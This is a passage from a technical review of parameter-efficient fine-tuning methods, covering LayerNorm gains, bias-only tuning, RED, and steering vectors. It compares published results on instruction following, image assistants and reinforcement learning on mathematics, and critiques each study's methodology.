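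The 51,202 trainable numbers consist of 24 gain vectors and 24 bias vectors of length 1,024, plus 2,050 numbers in the output layer, so fewer than half are gains. Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained the gains and biases separately. Over eight tasks on BERT-large, training the gains and biases of every LayerNorm averaged 77.0, the biases alone 74.0 and the gains alone 71.3, compared with 79.9 for full tuning. The order was the same on a smaller BERT. Gains alone did nearly as well as gains and biases together on sentiment, with 91.6 against 91.9, but scored 69.5 against 80.2 on a task of labelling names in text.

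Qi and colleagues also found that in the later layers the gains changed more than the biases, although the biases were more useful. How much a parameter changes during tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters, which weakens the first reason for choosing the output LayerNorm.

Their results for text generation are more favorable to gains. They tuned GPT-2 medium, an early generative model, to summarize dialogues, and scored the summaries by word overlap with human ones. Full tuning scored 44.7, LayerNorm tuning 42.8 and bias-only tuning 39.3. Bias-only tuning already includes the LayerNorm biases, so switching to LayerNorm tuning added the gains, dropped all the other biases and raised the score by 3.5 points. However, all the methods used the same learning rate on this task, and bias-only tuning might have scored higher with a different one.

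Another difference between BERT and Llama is that BERT normalizes the residual stream after each addition, so a gain rescales the stream itself and affects every later layer's input. A Llama gain directly changes only the input to the next attention layer or MLP. Neither the BERT scores nor the GPT-2 scores can replace a test on a Llama-style model.

A better-known experiment from the same period trained even more parameters outside the normalization layers. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 and applied the model to problems such as classifying small images. They trained its LayerNorms and position embeddings, along with new input and output layers, and roughly matched transformers whose parameters were all trained.

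### Image assistants trained on 80,000 examples

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) ran the most ambitious test of gains in large models. In *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, they turned five language models into assistants that can discuss pictures. An image encoder called CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, converts each picture into a set of vectors. A matrix called the connector projects these vectors to the width of the language model, which then processes them like token embeddings.

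Training had two stages. Zhao and colleagues first trained the connector on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. They then trained on 80,000 examples of instructions about images, and compared several choices of what to train in this second stage. Two of those choices have similar names and very different sizes:

- "LayerNorm" trains the gains, the connector, all the word embeddings and the output head (the unembedding matrix). In a 7B model this is 3.78% of the parameters, some 270 million numbers, and the gains make up about a thousandth of them.
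- "LayerNorm-simple" trains only the gains, 0.004% of the parameters. The connector stays as the first stage left it, but at about 4 million entries it is still some sixteen times larger than all the gains together.

Zhao and colleagues' headline claim is an average improvement of over 20% on LoRA at the 13B size, which came from tuning the larger "LayerNorm" set. They report an average improvement of 4.3% on LoRA from tuning gains alone ("LayerNorm-simple"). The extra parameters help a lot with captioning MSCOCO photographs, where "LayerNorm" beat "LayerNorm-simple" on all five models. With Llama-2-7B, "LayerNorm" scored 88.85 and "LayerNorm-simple" scored 65.10.

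The next table gives scores for full tuning first, then for tuning the gains alone. MME perception and POPE consist of yes-or-no questions about pictures, and POPE tests whether the model reports objects that are not in the picture. The MSCOCO and Flickr30k scores measure how closely captions match human ones, and VQAv2 consists of open-ended questions.

| Language model | MME perception | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | POPE (popular objects) |
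|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 625.2 / 720.9 | 67.50 / 79.75 | 34.61 / 46.18 | 15.40 / 23.46 | 73.8 / 61.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 661.3 / 542.6 | 65.08 / 65.10 | 31.64 / 46.88 | 16.09 / 14.98 | 56.3 / 51.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 805.4 / 372.0 | 66.33 / 59.99 | 26.70 / 41.63 | 15.29 / 18.42 | 60.3 / 52.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 402.3 / 403.3 | 73.88 / 68.28 | 45.33 / 43.04 | 18.33 / 18.62 | 51.6 / 55.3 |
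| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 623.3 / 824.3 | 64.19 / 52.70 | 41.82 / 40.20 | 15.17 / 13.29 | 67.6 / 73.3 |

Training only the gains wins 13 of these 25 comparisons, two of them narrowly. Zhao and colleagues report that it scores on average 10% higher than full tuning on captions and open questions, and 7.9% lower on MME. Individual results vary widely around these averages. On MME perception, training only the gains gave 46% of the fully tuned score with Llama-2-Chat-7B and 132% with Llama-2-Chat-13B. The experiment does not show why the two models differ so much.

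The fully tuned models are also weak baselines. MME perception is scored out of 2,000, and random guessing would give about 750. Four of the five fully tuned models scored below that, presumably because answers that aren't a clear yes or no earn nothing. Two public models that Zhao and colleagues include for reference, mPLUG-Owl and MiniGPT-4, scored 967 and 867. The fully tuned 13B Llama-2 also scored well below the 7B one, which suggests a problem with the training. On POPE, random guessing would give about 50, and three of the five gains-only models scored between 51 and 56.

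Gains look best in captioning, but caption scores depend partly on format, since a model that writes one short plain sentence will match human captions better than one that chats. MiniGPT-4 has no captioning scores because it couldn't keep to the required format. Training the "LayerNorm" set on 20,000 conversations instead of all 80,000 examples hardly changed the MSCOCO captioning score of Llama-2-7B (86.80 against 88.85), but MME perception fell from 583 to 376, and POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, fell to chance.

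Zhao and colleagues tried eleven learning rates for each method and kept the one with the best Flickr30k score, although Flickr30k is also one of the five benchmarks. For either method, a rate that suits captions may not suit yes-or-no questions. Gain-only tuning is particularly sensitive to the learning rate. On Llama-2-13B, it scored 43.04 on Flickr30k at a rate of 3e-5 and 28.24 at twice that rate. (The appendix table that reports these runs swaps the 7B and 13B labels, judging by the main results and the recommended ranges.) The main table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

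We also cannot compute a recovery fraction, because the results include no score for a model after the first stage but before the second. Some of the behaviour attributed to the gains may therefore have come from the connector.

### What domain adaptation explains

Zhao and colleagues explain their results as domain adaptation, the adjustment of a trained network to a new kind of input. Earlier work had found that adjusting normalization layers helps image networks process unfamiliar kinds of images. The explanation is also plausible for a language model that is given pictures, because the vectors from the connector may not have the same typical size in each coordinate as word embeddings do. Gains can rescale the coordinates so that the frozen matrices produce useful outputs.

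The first of two tests froze either the connector or the gains in the "LayerNorm" set. By the paper's own averages, freezing the connector lowered scores on captions and open questions by 4.2%, while freezing the gains lowered them by 15.6%. The gains therefore contributed something that training the connector further did not.

The second test replaced CLIP with an image encoder trained only to classify pictures, whose vectors had never been matched to language. The "LayerNorm" version of Llama-2-7B then scored 66.22 on MSCOCO captions, against 47.75 for full tuning. But on POPE both versions scored between 50 and 52, so neither could reliably tell whether an object was present. On MME perception the "LayerNorm" version scored 302 and the fully tuned one 407. These results only weakly support the idea that gains connect images to language.

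Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models with tuned LayerNorms are more expressive than fully tuned ones, because their representations at different layers were less alike. For Vicuna-7B, the average cosine similarity was 0.585 with tuned LayerNorms and 0.624 with full tuning. But full tuning can't be less expressive in the ordinary sense, since it trains the gains too and can reach every model that training the gains alone can reach. When training only the gains does better, the reason must lie in the training. Full tuning may have overfitted the 80,000 examples, damaged abilities that the language model already had, or used a poor learning rate.

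The domain adaptation account also gives little reason to expect the same success in alignment. A base model has already been trained on plenty of questions, answers and dialogues, so instruction tuning on text has to change which continuation the model produces rather than adapt it to a new kind of input. Three of the five language models in the study, Vicuna and the two Llama-2-Chat models, were already chat assistants before they were trained on images. Only the two plain Llama-2 models had to learn to follow instructions at the same time, and both stayed close to chance on POPE with either method.

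### Training gains on text alone

Little direct evidence supports the claim that gains alone can align a base model. There seems to be no published comparison between a gains-only model and a fully tuned one after instruction or preference tuning on text. The tools already exist. Hugging Face's *LayerNorm Tuning*, a documentation page for a standard fine-tuning library, describes a ready-made option and shows it applied to Llama-2-7B, but the evidence it cites is the image study by Zhao and colleagues. LLaMA2-Accessory's *Language-only Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* gives a text-only recipe for the same model, but it trains the gains together with added biases, so it can't isolate the effect of the gains.

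At least one recent study has tested this for reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen restricted methods on mathematics, using about 17,400 training problems. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating R1. Qwen uses RMSNorm, so "LN tuning" here means training only the gains.

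| What they trained | Reported overall accuracy | Plain mean of the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Gains | 41.8 | 36.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Whole model | 44.9 | 38.8 |

By the reported figures, tuning only the gains recovered 0.30 of the improvement from full tuning, and LoRA recovered 0.45. But these figures are not plain means of the six benchmark scores in the same table. A plain mean puts the gains-only model half a point below the starting model and LoRA level with it, which makes the recovery fraction for gains negative. The differences are small on either measure, and three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so it is safe to conclude only that tuning the gains changed the scores very little.

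Yin and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that reinforcement learning needs a minimum of expressivity and that methods which train only scaling vectors fall below it. One of those methods, IA³, multiplies the keys, values and MLP activations by new vectors that start at 1, so before training it is identical to the starting model. During training it fell from 40.5 to 22.3. A lack of expressivity could have stopped IA³ from improving, but it can't explain this drop, because IA³ could have stayed at 40.5 by leaving its vectors at 1. The drop therefore came from a problem in the optimization.

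The learning rate may well have hurt the gains too, by being too low rather than too high. The main comparison used 1e-5 for every method. ValizadehAslani and Liang searched between 1e-4 and 1e-3 for LayerNorm, and Qi and colleagues went as high as 1e-2. In the image study, the best rate for gains alone was 1e-3 on Llama-2-7B but 3e-5 on the 13B model. Yin and colleagues did try other rates, but on LoRA, and all were lower than 1e-5. With Adam, the usual optimizer, a parameter typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Over the 1,024 steps of this experiment, a gain of 1 could therefore have changed by at most about 0.01.

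## Can biases alone turn a base model into an assistant?

BitFit, the bias-only method that Ben-Zaken and colleagues introduced for BERT, matched full fine-tuning on average, but it did better on small training sets and worse on large ones. On the four GLUE tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, training only the biases of BERT-large gave better validation scores than training the whole model. On every task with more than 60,000 examples, full fine-tuning did better, by up to 2.1 points. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, BitFit also led when the training set was small and fell behind as it grew. Full fine-tuning usually reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training data, but its accuracy dropped more than BitFit's on new examples, so BitFit's advantage with little data probably comes from overfitting less.

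Ben-Zaken and colleagues also tested whether biases are special. On the smaller BERT, training only a new output layer gave an average score of 62.1, training the biases as well gave 82.4, and full tuning gave 82.3. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters in place of the biases gave 78.5, or 81% of the gain from training the biases.

An assistant has to write whole answers to all kinds of requests, and the models used are much larger than BERT. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods that train few parameters, cites several studies in which BitFit performed much worse than full tuning on models with more than a billion parameters.

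### Bias-only instruction tuning

*Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Pengfei He, 2024) tested instruction tuning with only the biases trained. It used a version of Google's T5-3B that had received extra next-token training. T5 processes its input with one network and generates its output with another. The training data covered 707 tasks, each with a written definition and 100 examples, and the test used 119 tasks the model had not seen. On a measure of word overlap with reference answers, full tuning scored 47.8, LoRA at its best setting scored 47.1, and tuning only the biases scored 41.5. The biases made up 0.04% of the model, or over a million parameters. T5 has almost no biases of its own, so most of these must have been added.

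The study reports no score for the untrained model. Prompt tuning, which here trained only a soft prompt of eight vectors, scored exactly 16.3 at all five learning rates, so it apparently changed nothing. If 16.3 is close to the untrained score, training only the biases achieved about 80% of the gain from full tuning.

Bias-only tuning was very sensitive to the learning rate. It scored 1.3 at a rate of 1e-5, 35.0 at 1e-4, 41.5 at 5e-4 and 20.8 at 1e-3. The best rate for full tuning was 1e-5, so using that rate for both methods would have suggested that biases can't learn to follow instructions. The best rate for biases may also lie between the rates tested, in which case 41.5 underestimates what bias-only tuning can achieve. Limited expressivity is the proposed explanation for the remaining gap, and it may be right, but a search over five rates can't establish it.

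### Biases trained together with other parameters

Gao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter V2*, added a bias to every linear layer of Llama, along with a scale:

$$y = s \cdot (Wx + b)$$

The bias $b$ starts at 0 and the scale $s$ at 1, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The scale multiplies the rows of $W$, whereas a norm gain before the layer multiplies the columns. Gao and colleagues also unfroze the norm gains and kept the learned prompts of the first LLaMA-Adapter, a form of prefix tuning applied in most layers. By their count, they trained 14 million parameters in total, of which the new biases and scales made up about 5 million.

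They compared how well the two versions followed instructions by printing their answers side by side. When asked for three ways to develop critical thinking, the first version gave three short phrases, while the second explained each of its three suggestions. But the second version had also been trained on 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and one would expect such data to lead to longer answers whichever parameters were trained.

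For a second comparison, they trained a chatbot on 80,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. GPT-4 compared its answers to 80 questions with ChatGPT's and rated the chatbot's better on 50 of them. This version used the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, while the other model in the comparison, the fully tuned Vicuna, had 13 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter version of the chatbot could answer questions, but Gao and colleagues describe its understanding of context as "not very accurate". They did not fully tune the 65B model or remove the biases, scales, gains and prompts one at a time. The result therefore shows that tuning these small sets of parameters together can turn a large base model into a good chatbot, but not how much the biases contributed.

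The bias-and-gain recipe from LLaMA2-Accessory is closer to a bias-only test because it drops the learned prompts. It trains on GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions and comes with a downloadable model but no scores. The recipe for multi-turn conversations on the same page adds LoRA.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a better-controlled comparison with far fewer parameters in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*. Their method, RED, multiplies the output of each MLP by one trained vector and adds another. For Llama-2-7B, these vectors contain 262,144 numbers in total, as many as two bias vectors per layer. They trained the base model on the highest-rated responses in UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with four rated responses each. They then used AlpacaEval to measure how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older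 OpenAI model.

| Llama-2-7B after instruction tuning | Trainable numbers | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 6.7 billion | 80.93% | 16.22% | 46.55% |
| LoRA | 8.39 million | 81.48% | 15.01% | 44.42% |
| RED | 0.26 million | 81.69% | 11.90% | 42.27% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so differences of less than one point are noise, and the three methods tied. RED was behind on mathematics and knowledge, where even a well-written answer must be correct to score. It also trained for ten passes over the data while the other methods trained for three, which may have been unfair to them. The tie may not mean that full tuning had reached a ceiling. *ReFT* (2024) includes the same three win rates and reports 85.60% for its own method, which makes small, input-dependent edits to the residual stream and trains as few parameters as RED.

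Wu and colleagues tested the two vectors separately only on RoBERTa. The average score over three classification tasks was 82.4 with both, 81.1 with the bias alone and 70.0 with the scale alone. If the same holds for Llama-2, the bias also produced most of the effect in the chat experiment, but nobody seems to have run that ablation.

### Which attention bias to train

Huang and colleagues trained one kind of attention bias at a time, mostly on about 1,000 examples per task. Their algebra, described earlier, predicts that a value bias helps most, a query bias less and a key bias not at all. The next table gives their results on sentiment (SST-2) and question answering (SQuAD) for two generative models, OPT and Llama-2. OPT has biases from pretraining, but Huang and colleagues had to add them to Llama-2.

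| Trained part | OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | OPT-6.7B, SQuAD | Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | Llama-2-7B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2 | 36.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Key biases | 61.2 | 37.4 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| Query biases | 80.3 | 75.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| Value biases | 95.2 | 86.9 | 94.9 | 89.4 |
| LoRA | 95.1 | 85.7 | 95.6 | 90.4 |

The OPT results fit the algebra closely. OPT does not use rotary encoding, so the key bias should cancel, and training it barely changed the scores. The key bias need not cancel in Llama-2, but we cannot tell whether training it helped without the untrained model's scores. Training the value bias gave scores close to LoRA's with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

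Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that BERT's query biases change more during training than its value biases, which suggested that the query biases matter more. But when Huang and colleagues trained each kind separately, they found that the value biases matter more. The gains and biases of LayerNorm show the same mismatch between how much parameters change and how much they matter.

None of these tasks involves chat, so the practical lesson for chat is indirect. A steering vector acts as all three biases at once, and these results suggest that the value part provides most of the benefit. A less resource-intensive design would add a vector only to that part.

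### The "instruct vectors" experiment

The cleanest test of biases alone is informal. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how one person trained steering vectors for Qwen3-4B-Base on a home graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights were all frozen and stored at reduced precision. The vectors were the only trainable parameters, with no gains, scales, prompts or LoRA.

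The simpler version adds one vector of length 2,560 to the residual stream at the end of each of the 36 layers, for a total of about 92,000 numbers, or 0.002% of the model. The larger version has three vectors per layer, one after attention, one after the MLP and one at the end of the layer, for about 276,000 numbers. The last two are exactly redundant, rather than nearly redundant as the author reported, because the layer adds the MLP's output to the stream with no operation in between. Only about 184,000 of the numbers are therefore independent.

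Training used ordinary next-token prediction on conversations from the Tülu 3 instruction-tuning data, with a penalty on the size of the vectors. In two runs the author fixed each vector's length at 1 instead.

| Run | Conversations | Vectors per layer | Limit on vector size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | penalty 0.002 | 3 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | length fixed at 1 | 3 |
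| 3 | 20,000 | 1 | penalty 0.0008 | 3 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1 | length fixed at 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1 | penalty 0.002 | 3 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 3 | penalty 0.002 | 3 |
| 7 | 20,000 | 3 | penalty 0.002 | 3 |
| 8 | 20,000, shuffled | 3 | penalty 0.002 | 3 |
| 9 | 100 | 3 | penalty 0.002 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | penalty 0.002 | 15 |
| 11 | 1,250 | 3 | penalty 0.0000001 | 5 |

Runs 4 and 11 produced gibberish. Run 11 had almost no penalty and started from vectors a hundred times larger than those in the other runs. For the other nine runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, graded conversations on 25 tasks for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and whether the model ended its turn properly. In a typical task, the user asks for the capital of France, then for more about its history, then for its population.

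With the best vectors, the base model scored close to Qwen's instruction-tuned version on this test. The steered model followed instructions, took turns in conversation and consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant. In the best runs, using three vectors per layer scored half a point higher than using one. More data did not clearly help, and the author's favourite was run 6, which used 1,250 conversations.

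The steered model's main failure was in ending its turns. It produced the end-of-text token much more often than the base model, but less reliably than the instruction-tuned one. When it didn't produce the token, it went on to write the user's next message. At its best setting, run 6 usually lasted six to eight exchanges before this happened. Long conversations and repetitive ones, such as a series of sums, broke down sooner.

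The training set-up may explain part of this failure. Memory limits restricted each training example to 256 tokens, and many answers in a modern instruction dataset are longer than that, so the vectors were probably trained on many answers with the ending cut off. The loss also included the user's messages, which trained the vectors to produce them. The runs with 20,000 conversations were worse at ending turns, and the additional conversations happened to have longer user messages and shorter answers. Repeating the runs with longer examples and a loss on only the assistant's text would show how much of the failure is due to the biases themselves.

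### What happens when the vectors are scaled

Multiplying the trained vectors by a constant shows what they push the model toward. In run 6, a factor of 1.5 improved the conversations, so the penalty had probably kept the vectors too small. At about 3 the model tended to answer in Spanish, and beyond about 4 it ended its answer immediately. The vectors therefore contain more than an "assistant" direction. They also contain a general push toward the end-of-text token, which dominates at large factors.

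Multiplying the vectors by -1 reverses their direction. The model then rarely ended its turns, but it still continued the text as a conversation. So the base model picks up the conversational format from the prompt, not from the vectors.

The vectors are also tiny. In most runs, their lengths started at about 0.5 in the first layer and fell in later layers. By comparison, the activations of the base model and Qwen's instruction-tuned model differ by roughly 400 to 1,000 after the first five layers, according to the post. Its author infers that the two kinds of tuning work by very different mechanisms.

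That inference compares a cause with an effect. The activation difference includes everything the tuned layers have done by that point, while 0.5 is the length of a single vector before any layer has responded to it. The difference should instead be compared with how far the stream moves in the steered model. A few coordinates with very large values, which are common in language models, may also account for most of the difference while having little effect on behaviour. And full tuning can produce a shift that a constant vector imitates well. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found that adding the average activation difference at one layer made a base Llama-3.1-8B give in to cues in the prompt about as much as its tuned version does.

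The experiment was small. One person ran it on one model, with one grader whose scores did not always match the author's own impression of the runs. It did not include LoRA or full tuning on the same conversations, so the comparison with Qwen's instruction-tuned model cannot separate the effect of the choice of parameters from that of a much larger training effort. It also did not test a base model with a few example conversations in its prompt, an obvious alternative that needs no training. Still, the central observation does not depend on precise scores. A base model with nothing added but constant vectors held a coherent conversation as an assistant, and anyone can check this with the published code.

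### Why so little may be enough

If base models already connect instructions with suitable answers, training only has to make such answers likely enough for the model to produce them. To test this, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, first checked whether Llama-2-7B, given an instruction, assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to an equally good answer to a different instruction. The base model did so for 80.4% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned model for 77.4%.

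They then trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers with the instructions removed. This can teach a model what answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which instruction. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a model trained on the same answers with their instructions, where 50% would be a draw, while the base model won 2.4%. Training on narrow tasks also worked, but less well. A model trained only on grade-school mathematics won 23.7%, and one trained only on poems won 22.9%, because both gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which mostly replied with more chess.

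The most relevant experiment for biases involved no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand, each of which gives a score to some of the words the model could produce next. If $r(w, x)$ is the total score of word $w$ after text $x$, the new probability is

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; e^{\,r(w,x)}$$

This is the same as adding $r(w,x)$ to the score that the unembedding matrix gives to $w$ before the softmax.

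**Ending the answer.** The end-of-text token gets a score of $15 \times \text{length}/250$, where length is the number of tokens in the answer so far. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which multiplies the token's relative probability by about 400. If the base model gave the token a probability of 0.1%, the score would raise it to about 29% after 100 tokens and 89% after 150. Every answer in the experiment ended before 250 tokens.

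The scores of 15 vocabulary items each change by a fixed amount at every step. The angle brackets and vertical bar that make up the role markers get -4, so the model is less likely to start a new turn. Two forms of "I" get -5, "We" gets -3 and "should" gets -6, because the base model often used these words to begin a refusal or dodge the request. "What" gets -3 in the paper's table but -5 in its code. The exclamation mark, the line break and five pieces of formatting for lists and headings get +1.

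**Avoiding repetition.** Every word that has already appeared has its score lowered by 1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth. The paper describes this as applying to words in the answer, but the published code starts counting at the user's message, so it also discourages the model from repeating the question, a common habit of base models.

| Rules applied to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
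|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| All except ending the answer | 10.4% |
| All except avoiding repetition | 14.3% |
| All except the fifteen fixed changes | 16.3% |

With the rules, a model that almost never gives an acceptable answer beats a properly tuned model about a quarter of the time. The answers are coherent but uneven. Hewitt and colleagues print three that they did not cherry-pick, and consider only one really good. They chose the rules and weights by hand using a separate set of 56 instructions, so a systematic search might do better.

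Only the fifteen fixed changes are literally an output bias, a constant added to the scores regardless of the text. A steering vector $s$ after the last layer can produce them because it adds about $u_w \cdot s$ to the score of each word $w$, where $u_w$ is that word's row of the unembedding matrix. The vector has 4,096 coordinates, so it can easily match fifteen chosen values, though it will change the scores of other words a little. Reinforcement learning also produces vectors of this kind. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the trained last-layer vector mostly made the answer more likely to begin with "To" or "Step".

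One of the other two rules depends on the length of the answer and the other on the words so far, so no constant added at the output can reproduce either. The fixed changes were also the least important of the three rules. Removing them lowered the score by 8 points, compared with 14 for the ending rule and 10 for the repetition rule. Hewitt and colleagues did not test the fixed changes alone.

A vector in an earlier layer can do more, because the frozen layers above it can turn a constant shift into one that varies with the text. If some of those layers already track how complete an answer is, a steering vector could strengthen their effect on the end-of-text token. The instruct vectors evidently did some of this, because the model ended many turns at sensible places. But their two weaknesses, missed endings and repetitive conversations, are the same problems for which Hewitt and colleagues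 needed rules that a constant bias cannot express. The match may be a coincidence, given that training examples were cut off. If it isn't, biases can make a model sound like an assistant more easily than they can make it stop at the right point.

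## Can biases alone match reinforcement learning on reasoning?

Answers to mathematics problems are easier to score than the quality of a chat assistant because a program can check them. The strongest evidence for training only biases therefore comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting with the experiment by Sinii and colleagues used earlier to illustrate recovery fractions.

### One vector per layer, trained on rewards

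Sinii and colleagues started every layer's vector at zero. For each problem the model sampled 16, 64 or 128 solutions, depending on the model. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. If $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$ out of $N$, training changes the probability of that solution in proportion to

$$a_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j r_j$$

Correct solutions become more likely and incorrect ones less likely. If every solution to a problem fails, every $a_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

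They trained four models on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems), and compared the vectors with full tuning and rank-4 LoRA. Each test used 500 problems, with scores averaged over eight sampled answers per problem. The table covers models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Full tuning | Vectors | LoRA | Recovery, vectors | Recovery, LoRA |
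|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.63 | 78.91 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.26 | 86.49 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.08 | 76.49 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.51 | 44.48 | 51.39 | 53.68 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.73 | 70.44 | 65.27 | 69.35 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
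| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.76 | 27.39 | 22.05 | 24.32 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.51 | 52.39 | 50.81 | 50.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain in every row of the table. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the reasoning skills were already in the base models, on the working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features. The table has no error bars, and with 500 problems a difference of a point or two means little.

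Both restricted methods beat full tuning by seven points or more for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, probably more because the full run did poorly than because the vectors did well. As with the gains-only image assistants, the cause must lie in the training, not in what full tuning can express. One possible cause is the learning rate of 2e-5, twenty times the rate Cai and colleagues later used for reinforcement learning with full tuning.

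Sinii and colleagues also tested every model on the dataset it had not trained on. On MATH, vectors trained on GSM8K scored at most 3.5 points lower than vectors trained on MATH itself, and with the base Llama they scored slightly higher (22.81 against 22.05). With full tuning, training on GSM8K instead of MATH lowered the score by 3.7 to 10.5 points. GSM8K's grade-school word problems can't teach much competition mathematics, so most of what the vectors learned must be useful for any mathematics problem, such as writing out the steps and boxing the answer. Full tuning seems to have taught the models more that was specific to the harder problems, at least for Llama.

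### Why LoRA usually scores higher

LoRA beat the vectors in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, training set and test set. Sinii and colleagues applied it to only one matrix in each layer, the one that projects the MLP's hidden units back down to the residual stream. If $m$ is the vector of hidden-unit activations at a token, the two methods change the stream $h$ as follows:

$$\text{vectors: } h' = h + s \qquad\qquad \text{LoRA: } h' = h + BAm$$

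The four columns of $B$ are directions in the residual stream, like steering vectors. The product $Am$ gives the strength of each direction, which the model recomputes at every token. This lets LoRA promote the word "therefore" only where a conclusion is due, while a steering vector for that word would promote it everywhere, including in the middle of an equation.

The vectors scored below full tuning in ten of the 16 combinations. LoRA narrowed the gap in nine of those and eliminated it in two, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always bridges the gap. On the 8B Llama, LoRA had about 2.4 million trainable parameters, 18 times as many as the vectors, so the comparison can't show whether LoRA helped because its changes depend on the token or because it has more parameters. The 13-parameter experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests that the number of parameters matters less than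 one might think.

Fixed vectors work poorly in the layers closest to the output. In a better-controlled test, Cai and colleagues multiplied a vector in one of these layers by a strength computed from the token's own state. This improved scores at all four layers they tried, but a control with the same number of parameters and a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement. They suggest that varying the strength matters less for early vectors because the frozen layers after them already turn a constant shift into one that varies with the text.

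In the conference version of their paper, published later in 2025, Sinii and colleagues argue that millions of adapter weights are unnecessary. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support this claim, but on the other three models, LoRA's extra parameters raised scores by two to six points.

### What the last-layer vector learned

Sinii and colleagues first tried to interpret each vector by finding the 50 tokens whose unembedding rows were closest to it in direction, then asking OpenAI's o3 model to group those tokens by topic. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the layer 17 vector was close to words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the layer 30 vector was close to "because" and "therefore". They interpreted this as the model checking its steps in the middle layers and linking them in the late layers.

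This reading is doubtful for the middle layers. The method ignores everything the later layers do to the vector, as the researchers acknowledge, and a capable language model can find a theme in many lists of 50 words. Cai and colleagues applied a similar method to their own vectors and to random ones. In the lower and middle layers, the trained vectors favoured particular words hardly more than the random vectors did. They clearly favoured particular words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", only from about layer 26, and the vectors in those late layers worked worst.

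*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by largely the same group as the first paper, uses interventions instead. In the February 2026 version, the group trained a vector at only one layer at a time, for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each model by its average on six mathematics benchmarks, some much harder than GSM8K. Qwen scored 14.3 before training, 43.8 with full tuning and 42.9 with vectors in all layers. With a vector at just one layer, it usually scored between 35 and 40. With a vector at only the last layer, it scored 29.4, which is still about half of the improvement from full tuning.

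Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last layer, so a vector there can do little more than raise the scores of some tokens and lower others. The group measured how the vector changed each token's probability on 1,000 problems. By far the largest change was at the first token of the answer, where the vector made "To" more likely, as in "To solve this problem". When they added "To" to the end of each prompt, the untrained model's average score rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector.

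The vector adds the same amount to the score of "To" at every position, but this has little effect later on. After the softmax, the added score multiplies the token's relative probability by a fixed factor, which matters only where "To" was already a plausible next word.

The effect was weaker in Llama. The last-layer vector recovered only about 20% of the gain from full tuning and mostly made "Step" more likely as the first word. When the model always chose its most likely token, the vector gave no improvement (21.6 against 21.5), but adding "Step" to the prompt did help. The paper suggests the vector does some harm later in the answer because it stays active after the first word.

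### Tracing the penultimate vector through the last layer

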